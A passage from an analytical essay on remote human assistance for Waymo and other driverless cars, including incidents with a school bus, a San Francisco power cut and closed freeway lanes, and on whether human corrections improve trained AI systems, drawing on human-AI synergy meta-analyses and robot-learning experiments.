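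Other companies give more detail about how they use past cases to train people. May Mobility turns badly handled sessions into simulations for its assistants, and Waymo's trainees practise on recordings of real events. Aurora reviews recorded sessions for "product enhancements", which could include retraining the software or redesigning the assistants' screens.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

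On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The US National Transportation Safety Board describes what happened next in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car sent an assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

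The investigation is still open, but the human error is clear. The software's safeguard also failed. Every company assured Markey that its cars would reject dangerous advice, and his office cites this case as a reason to doubt that. Such a safeguard can catch advice that conflicts with the sensor data, such as a path through a cyclist. But the car sent this question because its software had not determined whether the signals were active, so it had little information for detecting a wrong answer.

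The handover may have made the error more likely. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 98 of every 100 such questions concern buses with their signals off. An assistant who always answered "no" without looking would be very fast and right 98 per cent of the time. Waymo measures its assistants on correctness and handling time, so this one would do well on both until a bus was loading. Mixing in test questions about buses with their signals on would expose the habit.

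Markey's office also asks whether the assistant held a US driving licence. The assistant worked in Michigan, so Waymo's use of overseas staff does not explain the mistake.

If Waymo added this exchange to its training data without checking it, the policy would learn that a bus with flashing lights and extended arms is not loading. A reviewer would have to correct the label first, which should be easier when they can replay the video without time pressure.

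Better assistants would not have prevented all the school-bus violations. A month earlier, Waymo had recalled 3,067 vehicles over a software fault. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, cars that had stopped for a school bus could set off again before the bus had switched off its lights or folded in its arm. A software recall usually means an update sent over the air, and this one does not seem to have solved the problem. NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026, and The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy.

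### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out. Waymo's software correctly treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but the car may first send a request to a human assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, then wait for the answer.

This worked for the first few hours. Waymo (2026) told the California regulator that at about 5 pm, requests rose far above their usual volume and answers slowed. Some cars stood still at dark junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

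Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo vehicles drove in the affected area, and the fleet made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After over 96 per cent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Staff had to retrieve the car in the remaining cases, at most 63. First responders moved two cars themselves. Waymo points out that the total includes stops in ordinary traffic jams and behind other vehicles, so it overstates the number of stops caused by the unlit traffic lights.

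The main failure here was in the handover, not in the driving software or the work of individual assistants, because the cars depended on a confirmation that too few people were available to give. If ten assistants can each answer three questions a minute, hardly any cars wait when 20 questions arrive each minute. At 40 a minute, the backlog grows by ten a minute, so after half an hour 300 cars are queued and the last must wait another ten minutes. One assistant for 43 cars may be enough when requests arrive independently, but a power cut makes them all arrive at once.

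Waymo's remedies reduce the need for assistants. Staff now get an alert when questions about dark traffic lights suddenly increase, and Waymo can mark a whole district as blacked out for the entire fleet. Cars there then send fewer requests, so one update can replace hundreds of separate answers.

Tesla told the regulator that its cars completed every ride that day without interruption. The comparison is poor because each car had a driver at the wheel who could look at the junction and drive through. It does show an advantage of having a helper on board, which is that the number of helpers always matches the number of cars.

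### Closed lanes and an officer's signal

On 19 November 2026 Waymo filed two more recalls, covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One concerned closed freeway lanes. According to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, three cars had entered closed construction zones in Burlingame, California, on separate occasions, and another had tried to get around a police car holding back traffic. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and banned them from freeways. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries, and stopped its freeway service nationwide.

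Waymo had already recalled its cars that summer for much the same fault. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the fault to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or failed to recognise the construction zone. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* lists 13 incidents, six in Phoenix and seven around San Francisco. One passenger said his car sped up among the warning signs and lights while police followed it.

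The software failed in these cases, and remote assistance offers little protection against such a failure because nothing prompts a request for help when the software classifies a closed lane as open. But people outside the car also made a mistake when they judged the first repair good enough to resume freeway driving. The cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn.

The other recall followed a collision at a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. A Waymo car obeyed an officer's signal, but then something briefly hid the officer from its sensors. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, an enthusiast website's summary of the filing, dates the crash to 8 May and says the car had stopped, then rolled forward once the junction looked clear. A crash report in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) describes what may be the same collision, in Austin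 that month, at 8 mph and with no reported injuries.

The software was at fault here too. It recognised the signal, a basic form of reading another person's intentions, but did not treat the order as still in force when the officer was out of view. Waymo finished updating the fleet on 6 November. An assistant could have told the car to stay put only if the car had sent a request before it moved.

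### Watching and answering

*Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, explained why people make poor supervisors of machines. Engineers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who must also watch for faults. Even highly motivated people can't keep up effective attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Their skills also fade with disuse, and they get less practice as the machine becomes more reliable. When something does go wrong, they need time to work out the state of the system.

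In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car with a safety driver on board struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but it kept changing its classification of her and its prediction of her path, and it never identified her as a pedestrian. The driver was looking at her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and also blamed Uber for poor oversight and for doing too little about the complacency that automation encourages. Uber had earlier cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one.

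Companies that use remote assistance have a good answer to Bainbridge's point about attention. They say their staff do a different job. Waymo stresses that its assistants do not continuously monitor any vehicle. They respond to specific requests, so they don't have to watch an uneventful road, and an assistant who feels tired can leave the pool without abandoning a car.

Remote assistance answers her other points less well. An assistant has only a few seconds to understand a scene they have just joined, whereas a safety driver has at least been present throughout. Remote assistance also relies on the software, rather than a safety driver, to notice that help is needed, so a confident misreading never reaches a person, as in plain uncertainty sampling. Remote assistance would probably not have saved Herzberg, since 5.6 seconds leaves little time for a question and an answer.

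Waymo leaves avoiding collisions entirely to the software, so its human assistants can help with a collision only after it has happened. In January 2026, one of its cars, travelling at 17 mph, hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, and caused minor injuries. The NTSB reports that an assistant called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

### What the crash rates measure

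In its letter to Markey, Waymo reported 90 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over its first 127 million driverless miles. By the summer of 2026 the figure was 92 per cent, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*. Waymo calculated both figures itself, and they reflect the combined work of the software, the assistants, the crews who fetch stranded cars and the managers who decide where the cars may drive. When Waymo takes its cars off the freeways, for example, the crash rate afterwards depends on that human decision as well as on the software's driving.

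Tesla more openly combines the contributions of the software and the human driver. It claims that drivers are seven times less likely to have an accident with its software switched on, but this figure is for supervised driving, in which a person watches the road throughout.

No company runs a comparison fleet without remote assistance, so outsiders can't tell how much the assistants contribute to safety. Their direct effect on crashes is probably small, since they don't handle emergencies. Assistants may prevent some crashes by guiding cars out of confusing scenes, and a wrong answer like the one in Austin could cause one.

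Waymo could test whether human assistance reduces injury crashes by withholding it from half its fleet, but the trial would need around 20 years to detect a 10 per cent difference reliably (with 80 per cent power at the 5 per cent significance level). Each half would need roughly 1,400 injury crashes, or about two billion miles at the crash rate Waymo reports, and the whole fleet drives four million miles a week. Long stops are far more common than injury crashes, so a trial that counted those could finish much sooner, though it would deliberately leave some passengers stranded.

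Waymo could answer part of the question from its logs by comparing the plan before each answer with what the car did afterwards, because its software keeps working while a request is open. Markey asked for nearly the same information, the proportion of sessions in which human input changes the driving plan, but Waymo withheld it along with the number of requests. Markey has since announced legislation that would impose reporting requirements on remote assistance (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

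## Whether human involvement improves the trained system

People can improve a system by working alongside it, or they can help train it and then let it run without them. Premise 4 of the argument for human input is about training, but the largest body of evidence is about people and AI working together.

*Augmentation* means that a person and an AI together do better than the person alone. *Synergy* means that they do better together than either does alone. *Training value* means that the AI does better on its own because people took part in its training.

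In an invented example, a driver handles 70 of 100 difficult scenes alone, a driving policy handles 85 alone, and the two handle 80 together when the driver supervises the policy. The pair shows augmentation because it handles 10 more scenes than the driver alone, but no synergy because it handles 5 fewer than the policy alone. Engineers then train the policy on the driver's corrections and test it without a driver, and it handles 88. The corrections therefore have a training value of 3 scenes, even though the driver's supervision lowered the score by 5.

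Premise 4 sets a higher standard. If spending the same money on simulation would have brought the policy to 90 scenes, paying the driver instead resulted in 2 fewer.

### People and AI deciding together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each difference as Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two average scores by the standard deviation and corrects for small samples. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 is a loss of 2.3 points.

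| Human-AI combination compared with | Results included | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person alone | All | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two alone | All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two alone | Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two alone | Creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better of the two alone | Person better than AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
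| The better of the two alone | AI better than person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, the combinations achieved augmentation but not synergy. Participants chose from a fixed set of options in decision tasks and produced something open-ended, such as a text, in creation tasks. Only 34 results came from creation tasks, and their interval includes zero, so they don't establish synergy. The difference between the two kinds of task is still statistically significant. Writing a reward function is closer to a creation task than taking the wheel is, and the Eureka team got better rewards when their program started its search from a human-written one.

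The last two rows show the largest difference. One team's experiments illustrate it, using the same set-up for several tasks: participants saw an item together with the AI's prediction. On fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent, and people with the AI 69 per cent. On pictures of birds, the AI was also right 73 per cent of the time, but people alone scored 81 per cent and people with the AI 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

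Some arithmetic supports their explanation, assuming that people and the AI make independent errors. To reach 69 per cent overall on the reviews, participants must have sided with the right one in about 60 per cent of the cases where exactly one of the two was right. Always trusting the AI would have been right in 69 per cent of those cases. On the birds, participants must have chosen correctly in about 86 per cent of such cases, while always trusting themselves would have been right in 61 per cent.

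### Rare errors, feedback and newer AI

The journal published the referees' comments, and one of them objects to judging combinations by their averages. According to Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, this referee argued that people supervise AI in high-stakes settings because of rare errors, which an average can hide. (The comment concerned a first version that covered only 25 papers, but it applies to the final one too.)

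Suppose an AI makes 100 errors in 10,000 decisions, 10 of them disastrous, and adding a person raises the total to 150 but cuts the disasters to 2. If a disaster does as much harm as 100 ordinary errors, the AI alone does 1,090 units of harm (90 + 1,000) and the combination does 348 (148 + 200). Vaccaro and colleagues accepted this point and now recommend measures that include the harm from each kind of error. The objection still needs evidence that people catch the disastrous errors, which the safety driver in Uber's fatal crash failed to do.

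Another referee wrote that some decisions may always require people because better performance can conflict with human values. That is a good reason to give people authority over certain decisions, but it is irrelevant to whether involving them in training improves the system.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, object that most of the experiments gave participants little chance to learn. They re-analysed the same 74 papers and found that a typical study had one session, about 30 trials, no practice and no feedback on whether participants were right. Only ten studies gave such feedback. Synergy averaged +0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without, though both intervals include zero. The contrast was clearer where the AI explained its answers, at +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. No study varied the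 feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies could explain these results. The objection still matters for training because a supervisor who watches a car for an hour sees the result of every correction.

Even as AI has improved, people and AI working together have still done worse on average than the better of the two alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered experiments with generative AI, almost none of which were in their earlier analysis. The combinations beat people alone by 0.53, but their difference from the better of the two was −0.35 (interval −0.52 to −0.18). Leaving out eight outlying experiments reduced the shortfall to 0.20. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of the task, although the researchers treat this as an idea to test in future experiments.

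Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the new analysis included the AI working alone, so more than nine in ten could not show whether the person hindered the AI. AI agents searched for papers, selected them and extracted the data. The three researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check. I would be cautious about the exact figures, but the loss is in line with the one they found in their 2024 analysis, which they did by hand.

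Unfamiliar cases matter most for the argument about human adaptability. In 2021, Liu and co-authors compared human-AI teams with an AI alone on examples unlike its training data. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the teams did no better than the AI alone on any of the three tasks.

### What carries over to training

In over 95 per cent of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed in 2024, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. That person's role is closer to a safety driver's than a trainer's, because they are still involved when the researchers measure performance.

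A loss in joint decisions therefore doesn't imply a loss in training. Suppose an AI labels 80 per cent of images correctly and each annotator only 70 per cent. An annotator who often overrules the AI will lower its accuracy. But if five annotators label each image independently, their majority is right 83.7 per cent of the time, so the AI could improve by training on the majority's labels. (If the annotators tend to make the same mistakes, the advantage shrinks or disappears.)

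Nor does a good joint performance imply training value, since one of Hug-DRL's rivals lost most of its gain once the corrections stopped.

Whether the human or the system performs better alone probably also matters in training. A policy improves during training but its supervisor may not, so someone whose corrections help in the first hour could be making the policy worse by the tenth, unless the corrections are given less weight over time, as in Hug-DRL.

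### Robots trained with and without corrections

Experiments with robot arms are some of the most direct tests of whether human involvement improves training. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced HIL-SERL, a method that later teams often use as a baseline. An operator first demonstrates a task 20 to 30 times. The robot then practises on real hardware while the operator watches and corrects it with a 3D mouse. The robot receives a reward only when a trained classifier labels the task complete. Half the examples in each training batch come from the human data and half from the robot's practice.

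For comparison, Luo and colleagues trained some robots with 200 demonstrations but no corrections, and others with no human examples. They tested each policy 100 times.

| Human examples | Inserting a memory card | Fitting a dashboard panel | Flipping an object in a pan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–30 demonstrations, with corrections where suitable | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 demonstrations, no corrections | 48% | 0% | 100% |
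| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The corrections made a large difference in the first two tasks but did not raise the success rate in the third, where Luo and colleagues considered interventions undesirable. The comparison is better than most because the robots without corrections received another kind of extra human data.

The methods may still have taken different amounts of time. Performing 200 demonstrations at about ten seconds each takes roughly half an hour, whereas training on the memory card task lasted an hour and a half with an operator present. Luo and colleagues do not state in the main text how long the robots without corrections trained.

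A robot that never completes the task never earns a reward, so it cannot learn which actions lead to one. An operator can solve this problem by guiding the robot to a few successes, which takes ordinary skill at the task. The trained policies could recover when someone forced the gripper open or moved the target, but Luo and colleagues attribute this robustness mainly to the robot's own exploration.

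The algorithm matters as much as the corrections. Imitation learning with the same number of practice attempts and corrections succeeded only 29 per cent of the time with the memory card and 41 per cent with the dashboard. None of these tests involved unstructured surroundings, so they don't show how well the policies would handle anything as unexpected as the sofa.

### Physical Intelligence and later work

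Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe a larger system from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. They started with a model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements, and improved it with a method called RECAP:

1. The robot attempts a task, and people label each attempt a success or failure. In some attempts an operator also steps in to correct it.
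2. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success.
3. The program uses these predictions to mark each action as better or worse than a threshold, and the policy trains on all the actions together with their marks.
4. In use, the program asks the policy for actions of the better kind.

The program marks every human correction as good. Amin and colleagues say this is reasonable if experts always correct well, but the study behind Q-OIL gives reason to doubt that they always do.

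On the harder laundry and espresso tasks, the robots completed more than twice as many attempts per hour after this training, and their failure rate fell by about half. But in the main experiments, the team did not compare training with and without corrections on the same task at equal cost. The team used no corrections for folding T-shirts and shorts, and successful folds per hour rose by 50 per cent over two rounds. In a stricter test, also without corrections, the robot learned to fold a shirt with its collar facing up and succeeded in 97 per cent of attempts. For box assembly, each round combined 600 unaided attempts with 360 that included corrections, and output doubled after the second round. Box assembly was a different and longer task, so the larger gain cannot be credited to the corrections.

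According to Amin and colleagues, operators can use corrections to fix large mistakes and show the robot solutions it would not find alone, but they cannot reliably improve subtle qualities such as speed. Even the robots that received no corrections depended on people to judge the results and reset the scene.

Corrections can also lead the learner to overvalue its mistakes. Suppose a robot knocks a memory card out of line and the operator rescues the attempt, succeeding 30 steps later. With a reward of 1 and a discount of 0.99, the critic may assign the mistake a value of 0.99³⁰, or about 0.74, although the robot would have earned nothing without help. *ReF-HIL* (2026) describes this problem and uses successful human experience as a separate reference for the critic. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) likewise traces misplaced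 credit to algorithms that treat every step of a rescued attempt alike.

*Res-HIL* (2026) limits what human corrections can change by keeping a trained imitation policy fixed and learning only an adjustment to its actions. The timing of interventions contributes to the reward. This improves how human input is used, but showing that the input was worth collecting takes a different experiment.

### What a fair test needs

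The test should give the same total budget to training with human involvement and training without it. The first budget has to cover recruitment, practice, supervision and the equipment that runs in the meantime. The second has to cover engineers as well as computing.

A study also needs enough real participants. If five people each train one policy and researchers test every policy on 1,000 drives, they measure the driving precisely but sample only five teachers. With ten policies in each group, a difference must be about 1.3 standard deviations or more for a study to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation with the same probability takes about 64 policies in each group.

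The scenes in the final test should be new to both the policies and the people who trained them. Some should be of an unusual kind, because another junction with different traffic is a weak test of adaptability. Nobody should help the policies during the test, and the score should exclude any stretch that a person drove.

Finally, researchers have to measure the capacity they want to credit. For adaptability, they could use the same design as for reward designers' creativity, testing each person beforehand and training one policy per person. With 64 participants, such a study would usually detect a correlation of about 0.34 or more. Researchers would need to measure practice and driving skill separately.

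### One budget spent three ways

Suppose a developer has $24,000 to improve a policy that fails in 40 of every 1,000 unusual scenes. The figures in this example are invented.

| Use of the money | What it buys | Failures per 1,000 scenes afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 300 hours at $80 | 22 |
| Recorded driving | 600 hours at $40 | 34 |
| Simulation | $12,000 of engineering and 6,000 computing hours at $2 | 25 |

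A paper that compared the supervised policy with the original could report 45 per cent fewer failures, but the reduction is 12 per cent compared with simulation. An 80 per cent chance of detecting that smaller difference would require about 40,000 test scenes per policy, before allowing for variation between supervisors.

The best plan may combine human supervision with simulation. Suppose the first 100 hours of supervision cut failures from 40 to 28, and the next 200 cut them only from 28 to 22. Those last 200 hours cost $16,000 and prevent 6 failures. If the same $16,000 spent on simulation would prevent 10, the developer should stop supervising after 100 hours and spend the money on simulation, which would leave 18 failures. This assumes that the two kinds of training do not simply fix the same faults.

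The ranking also depends on what the developer already owns. A developer with a good simulator could spend the $12,000 for engineering on another 6,000 hours of computing, and simulation might then clearly rank first.

### How the main experiments score

In the table, "partly" under unseen scenes means separate test scenes of a familiar kind.

| Experiment | Equal total cost | Real participants | Unseen scenes | No person at test | Capacity measured | Premise supported |
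|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hug-DRL, driving | No | 10 in main comparison | Yes, five | Yes | No | 3 |
| Cai and colleagues, driving | No | 5 | Partly | Yes | No | 3 |
| Brain-based reward, driving | No | 20 | Yes, a new town | Yes | Reactions only | 3 |
| Self-play with 30 minutes of human driving | Nearly | Recordings only | Partly | Yes | No | 3, and 4 for collisions |
| Gran Turismo rewards | No | 1 commentator | No | Yes | No | 3 |
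| Luo and colleagues, HIL-SERL | Partly | Operators, no participant sample | No | Yes | No | 3, and 4 in part |
| Amin and colleagues, RECAP | No | Operators, no participant sample | No | Yes | No | 3, weakly |

None of these experiments tests premise 1, which rests on Lu and colleagues' study. Newcomers in the Hug-DRL study helped without having practised, which slightly supports premise 2, but the mediocre corrections in the Q-OIL study count against it.

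The two partial entries for premise 4 support narrow claims. In HIL-SERL, human corrections helped more than extra demonstrations in two difficult assembly tasks. In the other study, half an hour of recorded driving reduced collisions with almost no downside. Neither study tested whether creativity, ethical judgement or emotional intelligence produced these gains.
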